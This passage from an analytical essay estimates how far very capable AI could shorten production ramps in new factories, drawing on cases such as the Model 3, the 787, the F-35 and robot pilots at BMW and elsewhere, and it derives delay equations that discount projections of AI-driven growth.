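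| Cause of delay | Example | Likely reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control software | F-35 computer upgrade | large |
| Training and forgotten skills | second 787 ramp | large, if robots do the work |
| Design errors that known facts could reveal | yellow circuit boards | moderate to large |
| Scheduling and supplier coordination | incomplete 787 sections | moderate |
| Defects that appear only in use | cracks in an F-35 test airframe | small |
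| Curing and endurance tests | Optimus hands | small |
| Machines on order and upstream capacity | 787 fasteners, Amazon's rockets | small at first |
| Approvals | Tesla's Berlin plant | depends on the regulator |

Slow software development is the clearest example of a cause of delay that AI could remove. Tesla's engineers took four weeks to rewrite the code for the worst part of the battery module line, and AI might have done it in days. Unfinished software also stopped deliveries of new F-35s for a year. But in both cases some of the hardware was also faulty or late, and the F-35 software still needed flight tests.

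Simulation has a mixed record. Computer models found fewer of the F-35's faults than the Pentagon had expected, and models of the 787's wing joint overestimated its strength. AI could build better models and run far more of them, but models also need measurements of the real material or process. The chemical plants that RAND studied worked better when engineers had more data from earlier plants. AI could choose more useful measurements, but people or machines would still have to take them.

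Companies that sell or use these tools report large savings. Automation World's *How Physical AI Can Solve Reindustrialization in the U.S* (2026) says that manufacturers using detailed computer models of their plants find up to 90% of errors before construction and halve commissioning time (the time needed to get installed equipment running). It also says Foxconn, an electronics manufacturer, cut the time to deploy robots by 40%. There doesn't seem to be a published controlled comparison of results with and without current AI, either for commissioning or for tuning a new process during a ramp.

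The evidence on scheduling is a little better. *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems* (2025), a review, describes a system that proposes production schedules for an LG Chem petrochemical plant, and staff choose which one to use. The plant uses the system, but the reported profit gains come from a simulator. A trial on a line that welds water heaters included an experiment that lasted about 13 minutes. *Logic-informed reinforcement learning for cross-domain optimization of large-scale cyber-physical systems* (2025) compared a learned scheduler with the existing one at a factory that makes parts for lift doors. The learned scheduler finished sooner and used less energy, but the test was a single order of five workpieces.

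None of these systems was managing a ramp. A better schedule can keep the slowest step busy, but it can't make that step faster.

AI could also have warned companies earlier about trouble at their suppliers. If an AI had had access to the test records of the subcontractor that built the worst part of Tesla's module line, it might have noticed the problem in time for Tesla to change the plan. However, suppliers may not want to share such records, and even with a warning, a company may not be able to get the parts it needs. Boeing knew it was short of fasteners but still couldn't get enough of them.

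Training could almost disappear, since a company can copy a skill from one robot to every other robot of the same type. Robots also wouldn't forget their skills during a long stoppage, whereas Boeing's workers forgot some of what they knew. These advantages may save less time than expected if most learning goes into equipment and procedures rather than workers' skills, as it did at the car plant that Levitt and colleagues studied.

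### Delays that consist of waiting

Some tests take a fixed amount of time. If a product will be used 40 hours a week, engineers can run it around the clock and simulate three years of wear in under nine months. But Tesla wants Optimus to do jobs that run around the clock, so testing its hands that way wouldn't save time. Engineers could test the hands under heavier loads, but they would first need to know how load affects wear, and they learn that from hands that have worn out. Testing a hundred hands side by side would reveal rare faults sooner, but it wouldn't make any hand wear out faster.

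Each trial of a new curing recipe for a 787's carbon-fibre sections also has a minimum length, because the resin has to harden under heat and pressure for at least one full cycle. AI could reduce the number of trials or run several at once.

A company waiting for a press or a gearbox depends on another factory's capacity. That factory could also use AI, but if it needs to expand, it faces its own ramp. AI's effect on approvals is harder to predict. AI could prepare the documents quickly and help regulators read them, but regulators often want physical evidence, such as inspections of repaired 787s.

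### Robots on working production lines

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a two-armed robot on an electric-motor line in South Korea. The robot inserted and soldered three cables in each motor. Workers had done this by hand because the cables bend and the holes leave only 0.3 to 0.6 millimetres of clearance.

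The robot finished 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes. Two of the motors' 324 cable joints failed, a success rate of 99.4% per joint. If the failures were on different motors, the success rate per motor was 98.1%.

Experienced workers took 141 seconds per motor. The robot took 159, or an average of about 172 with safety pauses included. The workers rest for ten minutes in every hour, which raises their average to about 169 seconds, so the robot nearly matched them. A person still had to load parts, remove finished motors and repair the two bad joints.

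Each learned skill needed less than 20 minutes of demonstrations, but developing and installing the station took over a year. Copies should be much quicker to set up. All the researchers work for Neuromeka, the company that developed the system and owns the factory, so an independent test would be more convincing.

The system uses ordinary robot programming for most of the job and learned skills only where the parts vary. π0.5, a general-purpose robot model, was less reliable than this system when trained on the same small amount of data and run on the same hardware. It was also less reliable than conventional programming at inserting cables.

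Siemens engineers had trouble with the same model at a factory in Erlangen, Germany, where they wanted a robot to take a transparent bag of accessories from a pile and tuck it into a box so that the box would close. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that after about ten hours of demonstrations, the success rates "did not meet expectations". The percentages it gives for each type of failure imply that at least 13 of 30 attempts failed in each of the two full tests, so at most 57% succeeded. Many failures happened because the cameras had a poor view, which should be fixable, and the engineers had only about two weeks at the factory.

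Humanoid robots have worked for longer at BMW's plant in South Carolina. Two robots made by Figure loaded sheet-metal parts into a welding machine in an 11-month pilot, according to Assembly Magazine (2025). Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that they loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds. Those hours would fill about 125 of the robots' ten-hour shifts, roughly half the weekdays in 11 months. Fortune (2025) reported that until March 2025 a robot had only practised there outside working hours, although Figure's founder had said in February that a "fleet" was already at work.

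BMW's pilot of the Figure 02 humanoid robot had targets of over 99% accuracy in placing parts and no human interventions, according to heise online's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s*. The robots' forearms sometimes failed because of heat, and Figure redesigned their electronics. BMW was satisfied enough to plan a trial of the next model in logistics, according to The Robot Report. But the pilot involved only one task, and people were still faster than humanoid factory robots in August 2026, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*.

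Robots are getting better at unfamiliar work. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports Figure's claim that its robots completed 56% of household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9% for a version trained without the company's data on human behaviour. Factory work would require a success rate far above 56%.

### Rescuing a line without people

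People rescued the Model 3 ramp by doing the work of broken machines and staffing a simpler assembly line. A plant without people would need something else to do both jobs.

Even the general-purpose robots of 2026 couldn't have rescued Tesla's Model 3 ramp. Tesla's "fluffer bot" failed to handle soft fibreglass mats, and such materials are still difficult for robots. People's Daily's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) calls separating two pieces of fabric a demanding test, because too much force distorts the cloth and too little fails to grip it. A rescue also has to happen at short notice. Tesla could move a worker to a new job within days, while Neuromeka needed a year to automate one station.

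The projections assume much better robots than these. If robots can do nearly everything a worker can, they could also do a broken machine's work, including at night, with no hiring or training. But the first such robots will come from factories that are still ramping up, so they may be scarce when other new plants need them most.

People could fill that gap for a while. Kokotajlo suggested in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that AI might at first coach unskilled workers through the job. In Asterisk, the journalist Timothy B. Lee predicts that companies will keep people for a long time to do the last 1% of tasks that robots can't. By Binder's arithmetic, output could still grow a hundredfold before labour ran short. Lee's stronger point is that someone has to be on site, even if a mine in Chile needs them for only a few minutes a day.

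AI could also design plants that keep running when a machine fails. In the earlier example of 300 lifters that each work 99.5% of the time, the line runs only 22% of the time. With an equally reliable spare beside each lifter, it runs 99% of the time if failures are independent. The company would have to buy twice as many lifters and find room for them, and a design fault would affect the spares too.

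### Scarce experts or missing facts

Optimists have a good case that past ramps were short of expertise. Tesla's chief executive helped calibrate a robot at two in the morning, which suggests that few people knew how. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* found that chip factories improved through deliberate work on yields and costs, not simply by making more chips. More and better engineers should therefore help factories improve faster.

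Davidson and Hadshar apply a similar argument to the whole economy. They estimate that AI could double output by bringing ordinary manual workers closer to the best, triple it by running every company as well as the best ones, and double it again as office workers move to manual jobs. They round the product to a tenfold increase before robots take over. This estimate assumes that the machinery can keep up.

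Sceptics reply that the missing knowledge is often not written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry vanishes but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because the thousands of specialists who know which settings a particular machine needs would be gone. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, answers that companies would have trained AI on this work because it is profitable, or that a sufficiently capable AI would learn it from textbooks and trial and error.

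Cotra's second answer accepts that some trials are necessary, so part of the dispute is about how many are needed. It also matters where the AI gets its information. *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations* (Tyre and von Hippel, 1997) found that different settings held different clues to what was wrong with a new machine. To find such clues, an AI in a distant data centre would need good sensors, or robots that can go and look.

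Adding AI can itself disrupt production. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied American factories using Census Bureau surveys for 2017 and 2021. At first, a one-standard-deviation increase in a plant's AI use was associated with a 1.3% fall in productivity. A method meant to isolate cause and effect gave a loss of about 44%, but only for businesses whose adoption depended on having the right skills, and the economists warn that this figure isn't typical. At older businesses, about half the loss was associated with abandoning management practices that had worked. Early adopters that survived grew faster later on.

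These results predate current AI. The same economists report in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (2026) that only 22.8% of plants used any AI in 2021. The results also reflect people learning to use a new tool, which matters less if AI runs the factory from the start. But they are the only evidence here from a large sample of plants, and they don't show AI making a change of process painless.

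Very capable AI would probably remove between a third and two-thirds of the ramp delay for a new product, and more for a close copy of a working factory. This is a guess, because nobody has measured it. Software, training and avoidable design errors caused much of the delay in past ramps, but so did late parts, faulty hardware and faults that took months of use to appear.

AI could also lengthen ramps by inventing more new production steps. If it prevented two-thirds of the faults in each new step but each new factory had three times as many new steps, there would be just as many faults. An owner could avoid this by saving up improvements for several generations of factories, as Intel does on a smaller scale, but would have to do without them in the meantime.

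## Calculating a discount for slow ramps

A late ramp can affect a projection in three ways. If the delay happens only once, the whole growth curve moves later. If it recurs in every generation of factories, growth itself slows down. If factories never reach their stated capacity, their output stays permanently lower, and growth is also slower if that output is used to build more factories. In a ten-year projection with a one-year doubling time, mistaking a repeated one-year delay for a single one overstates final output sixfold.

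### One late factory

The simplest case is a factory whose output doesn't go into other factories. Suppose a company says a new factory will build 30 satellites a week from its first day. Instead, output starts at zero and climbs in a straight line to 30 a week over the first year.

| Year | Promised | Built | Total built so far, as a share of the promise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,560 | 780 | 50% |
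| 2 | 1,560 | 1,560 | 75% |
| 3 | 1,560 | 1,560 | 83% |
| 4 | 1,560 | 1,560 | 88% |
| 5 | 1,560 | 1,560 | 90% |

The factory reaches its promised rate a year late but loses only 26 weeks of production, because it averages 15 satellites a week during the ramp. It would finish a network of 3,232 satellites, the size of Amazon's, in week 134 instead of week 108. A factory that built nothing for a year and then started at the full rate would also be a year late but would lose 52 weeks of production.

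Ramp delay is therefore a poor guide to how much output a company loses. A better measure is the output lost divided by the promised rate. The Model 3 ramp was 15 months late, but Tesla lost only 22 weeks of production at the promised rate, because it was making thousands of cars a week for much of that time. The first 787 ramp was 51 months late, and Boeing lost 49 months of production, because most of the delay came before the first delivery.

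A permanent shortfall in output adds to the delay every week. If the satellite factory levelled off at 18 a week, or 60% of its stated capacity, it would finish the network in week 206, almost two years late.

### A delay that happens once

When factories build more factories, lost output also means fewer factories later. Suppose output should double every year, but growth starts a year late and then proceeds as planned. From then on, output is half the projected level. Ten years after the planned start, it has grown 512-fold instead of 1,024-fold.

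Output still reaches the 1,024-fold level in year 11, only one year late. This correction suits one-time events, such as a late start at the first factory to make capable robots, but it is too small for problems that recur in each new plant.

### A delay in every generation of factories

Suppose that capital produces nothing until $L$ years after its owner commits it, and then works at full output. Let $K(t)$ be all the capital at time $t$, including what is not yet working, and let $g_0$ be the growth rate if all of it worked immediately. Only the capital that existed $L$ years ago is working now, so

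$$\frac{dK}{dt} = g_0\,K(t - L)$$

If capital grows steadily at a rate $g$, the stock $L$ years ago was $e^{-gL}$ times today's. Growth is therefore $g = g_0\,e^{-gL}$, which is the same as

$$g\,e^{gL} = g_0$$

For a one-year doubling time, $g_0$ is 0.693, and we can find $g$ by trial and error. With a lag of one year, a guess of 0.5 makes the left side 0.82, which is too high, and 0.4 makes it 0.60, which is too low. The solution is $g$ = 0.444.

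| Lag | Growth rate a year | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.693 | 1.00 years | 1,024-fold |
| half a year | 0.531 | 1.30 years | 203-fold |
| one year | 0.444 | 1.56 years | 85-fold |
| two years | 0.347 | 2.00 years | 32-fold |

The last row is easy to check. If capital doubles every two years, half of it is less than two years old and not yet working. Only the other half is producing anything, so growth is half as fast.

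These figures assume that new factories were already being built when the ten years began. If none were, no new capital would start working in the first year. With a one-year lag, output would grow only about 59-fold in ten years.

*Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025), a survey of mathematical methods, traces this kind of model to a 1935 paper by the economist Michał Kalecki. The survey's version subtracts wear from $g_0$ and interprets the solution as the fastest growth an economy can attain. *Endogenous growth and time-to-build* (Bambi, 2008) proved that such an economy has only one steady growth path and oscillates as it approaches that path. Growth could therefore be uneven in the early years, because a surge in investment produces a surge in working capacity one lag later.

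The survey also cites Koeva's finding that companies took about two years on average to install a plant. If owners spend evenly over those two years, the average wait between spending and completion is about one year, even without a ramp.

Most factories produce something while they ramp up. If output climbs in a straight line over $R$ years, the equation becomes

$$g^2 R = g_0\,(1 - e^{-gR})$$

A one-year ramp then gives a doubling time of 1.29 years, almost the same as the 1.30 years for a half-year lag. Both lose half a year of output, but the ramp slows growth slightly less because some of its output comes early enough to help build more factories.

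*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) spreads the delay out further, so that some investment starts working almost at once and some takes far longer than average. If the average delay is $L$, the condition is

$$g\,(1 + gL) = g_0$$

With an average delay of one year, the doubling time is 1.47 years instead of 1.56. In the paper's main example, the delay reduces the growth rate to 62% of what it would have been. The paper concludes that this effect can be ignored because its other numbers are much more uncertain. That is reasonable for judging whether growth could reach 30% a year. It would be a serious mistake in a forecast of how many robots the world will have in a given year, because at 62% of the original rate, 1,024-fold growth becomes just over 70-fold.

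The same lag slows growth by a larger proportion when growth is faster. A one-year lag adds only 3% to the doubling time of an economy that grows 3% a year, but it adds 56% to a one-year doubling time. It turns a six-month doubling time into a year and a one-month doubling time into five months. The fastest projections therefore depend heavily on how soon new factories work, and making the factories more productive can't fully compensate for a long wait.

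Investors face a milder version of this problem. Merrow and colleagues likened a first year without output to an extra year at the end of construction. They also calculated the price a hypothetical shale-oil plant would need to earn a 15% return. If it ran at 85% of design capacity throughout, it would need less than $40 a barrel. If it ran at 30% for the first three years, it would need more than $50, even if it ran at 90% from then on. In an economy whose capital could double every year, waiting would cost several times as much.

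### Capacity that factories never reach

If factories settle at a share $u$ of the output a projection assumes, the equation becomes

$$g\,e^{gL} = u\,g_0$$

At 60% and with no lag, a one-year doubling time becomes 1.67 years. Adding a one-year lag lengthens it to about 2.3 years, and output grows 21-fold in ten years. Calculating the two effects separately and multiplying them would give 2.6 years, which is too long because a lag slows growth less in an economy that is already growing more slowly.

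This correction applies to projections that start from stated capacity. Davidson and Hadshar's ratio starts from what American manufacturers actually produced, so reducing it for unreached capacity would count the shortfall twice. A forecast that adds up announced plants needs a separate reduction for those that companies never build, but if the owner cancels before buying equipment, the money can go into another factory.

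Low output can also reflect weak demand. In *Closing the Operational Performance Gap*, the consultancy IPA looked at projects that made less than 80% of their design capacity in the first year because of poor business planning. The companies had misjudged the market in about half of these cases, and the losses persisted beyond 18 months. IPA selected projects with this kind of problem, so that share doesn't apply to factories in general. Still, some of the shortfall at existing plants would disappear in an economy that could use every machine it made, although an AI-run economy might build the wrong mix of machines.

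*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that rapid expansion wastes investment rather than delaying output. In one example, investors put as much into computing in a year as the existing stock is worth, and lose about 70% of that investment to the costs of expanding so quickly. The stock then grows at a continuous rate of 30% a year and doubles every 2.3 years. The delay equation assumes that all the capital eventually works. Real ramps involve both waste and delay, since Tesla had to scrap some of its Model 3 equipment and wait for the rest to work. But the lag may need to be smaller in a model that already includes the cost of fast expansion.

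### Counting the same delay twice

National statistics already include some ramp friction. Kornfeld (2025) explains in *Comparing Estimates of Fixed Investment in Nonresidential Structures and Equipment* that the main US construction survey counts spending on a long project every month until it is finished, so recorded investment includes unfinished factories that make nothing. Statisticians estimate equipment investment mainly from manufacturers' shipments, so a machine can count as capital before it works properly. Power plants are an exception. The capital accounts count them when they come into use, according to a table note from BEA (2017), the US agency that publishes the figures.

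These practices make existing factories look slightly less productive than they are once they're running. If a share $v$ of today's capital is too new to work, the growth rate without any lag is

$$g_0 = \frac{g_{\text{measured}}}{1 - v}$$

If capital grows 3% a year and nothing wears out, about 3% of it is less than a year old. With a one-year lag, allowing for this shortens the doubling time from 1.56 years to 1.53. In practice, owners replace old plants, so the share of new capital is higher. If that share were 10%, the doubling time would be about 1.45 years.

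In an economy that doubles every year, at least half of all capacity is less than a year old. Today's figures therefore include only a small part of the friction such an economy would have, so the double counting is minor.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* describes a similar adjustment based on interest rates. Investors already bear a cost when their money is tied up in an unfinished factory, so measured capital includes some of the cost of waiting. At 5% interest, a two-year lag adds about 10% to the cost of capital. Binder writes that a projection, strictly speaking, should add only the cost above that amount, but he leaves out the adjustment because growth in his model is much faster than the interest rate.

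His growth rates include lags for construction and equipment, which average about 0.29 years when weighted by each type's share of capital. With that lag, the delay equation lowers his growth rate under emergency use from 0.70 to 0.59, the same figure his model of 398 industries gives, so the equation is a good substitute for the full model here. Adding half a year of ramp lag lengthens his doubling time from 14 months to 17, and a full year lengthens it to 20. Allowing for ramps in his model requires adding only the ramp lag, because the construction lag is already included.

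Discounting growth trends from young industries is more likely to count slow ramps twice. Denain and Rivière estimate that humanoid robot output was doubling every six months in 2025. At that pace, three-quarters of production capacity is less than a year old, so the trend already includes most of the effect of slow ramps. Wartime growth rates do too, so neither needs a ramp discount, though both may be poor guides for other reasons.

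Merrow and colleagues ran into the same problem with their results on construction costs. Some companies had started adding allowances from the study to their estimates. Anyone who then used the study to check those estimates would count the same allowance twice, so the researchers advised evaluators to find out exactly what each allowance covered.

The 66% average for plants with new steps comes from months 7 to 12, when some may still have been ramping up. Combining it with a one-year lag would therefore partly count the same shortfall twice. Even if average output had stayed at its initial 40% of design capacity for the first six months, the plants would have lost less than three months of production at the level they reached next. Their main problem was that many levelled off too low.

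### Low, middle and high discounts

The table below gives illustrative discounts for a projection that assumes a one-year doubling time and no lags. The inputs are judgements informed by the ramps in earlier sections, not published estimates. The "lag only" column applies to projections that use the measured output of established factories, and the "lag and shortfall" column applies to those that use stated capacity.

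| Case | Ramp lag | Share of stated capacity reached | Doubling time, lag only | Doubling time, lag and shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copied line, low | 0.1 years | 100% | 1.07 years | 1.07 years |
| Copied line, middle | 0.25 years | 95% | 1.16 years | 1.21 years |
| Copied line, high | 0.5 years | 90% | 1.30 years | 1.42 years |
| New product, low | 0.5 years | 90% | 1.30 years | 1.42 years |
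| New product, middle | 1 year | 80% | 1.56 years | 1.83 years |
| New product, high | 2 years | 60% | 2.00 years | 2.76 years |

The high case for a copied line is close to what happened at Tesla's Shanghai plant. In the 12 months from the start of trial production, the plant built about 80,000 cars against a listed capacity of 150,000 a year, a loss of five to six months of production. The pandemic and weak summer demand caused some of that loss, so the middle case uses a lag half as long.

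For new products, the middle case is close to the Model 3. The 22 weeks of lost production count only from when Tesla had promised to reach the full rate. A projection that assumes full output from the first day also has to count the production lost during the planned ramp in the second half of 2017. Counting from July 2017, Tesla lost about 47 weeks of production at 5,000 cars a week.

Hess (1985) found in *Review of Cost Improvement Literature with Emphasis on Synthetic Fuel Facilities* that companies typically need four or five years to fix basic performance problems in innovative process plants, which supports a long lag for the high case. If output rose linearly over four years, the effect would be close to a two-year lag. The first 787 ramp was worse than any case in the table. A four-year lag in every generation would give a doubling time of about 2.7 years, even if every factory eventually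 reached full capacity.

The shares of stated capacity are the least certain part of the table. Tesla's Shanghai plant reached about 90% in 2025 and its Berlin plant about 65% at its record quarterly rate, and the middle case for new products lies between these figures. The 60% in the high case matches Denain and Rivière's assumption for RoboFab. Weak demand may have held down output at both Tesla plants. If so, these shares are too low for an economy with unlimited demand.

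If very capable AI cut the ramp delay for a new product by a third to two-thirds, as guessed earlier, the middle lag would shrink from one year to four to eight months. The doubling time from the lag alone would then be 1.21 to 1.39 years, and output would grow roughly 145-fold to 310-fold in ten years, instead of 85-fold.

Applying the new-product discount to every factory would be too pessimistic if most factories were copies. Suppose the first robot factory delays growth by one year, and every later factory is a copy with the middle lag of three months. Output then grows about 216-fold in ten years and reaches the 1,024-fold level after about 12.6 years. If each generation made a new product instead, with a one-year lag, reaching that level would take 15.6 years.
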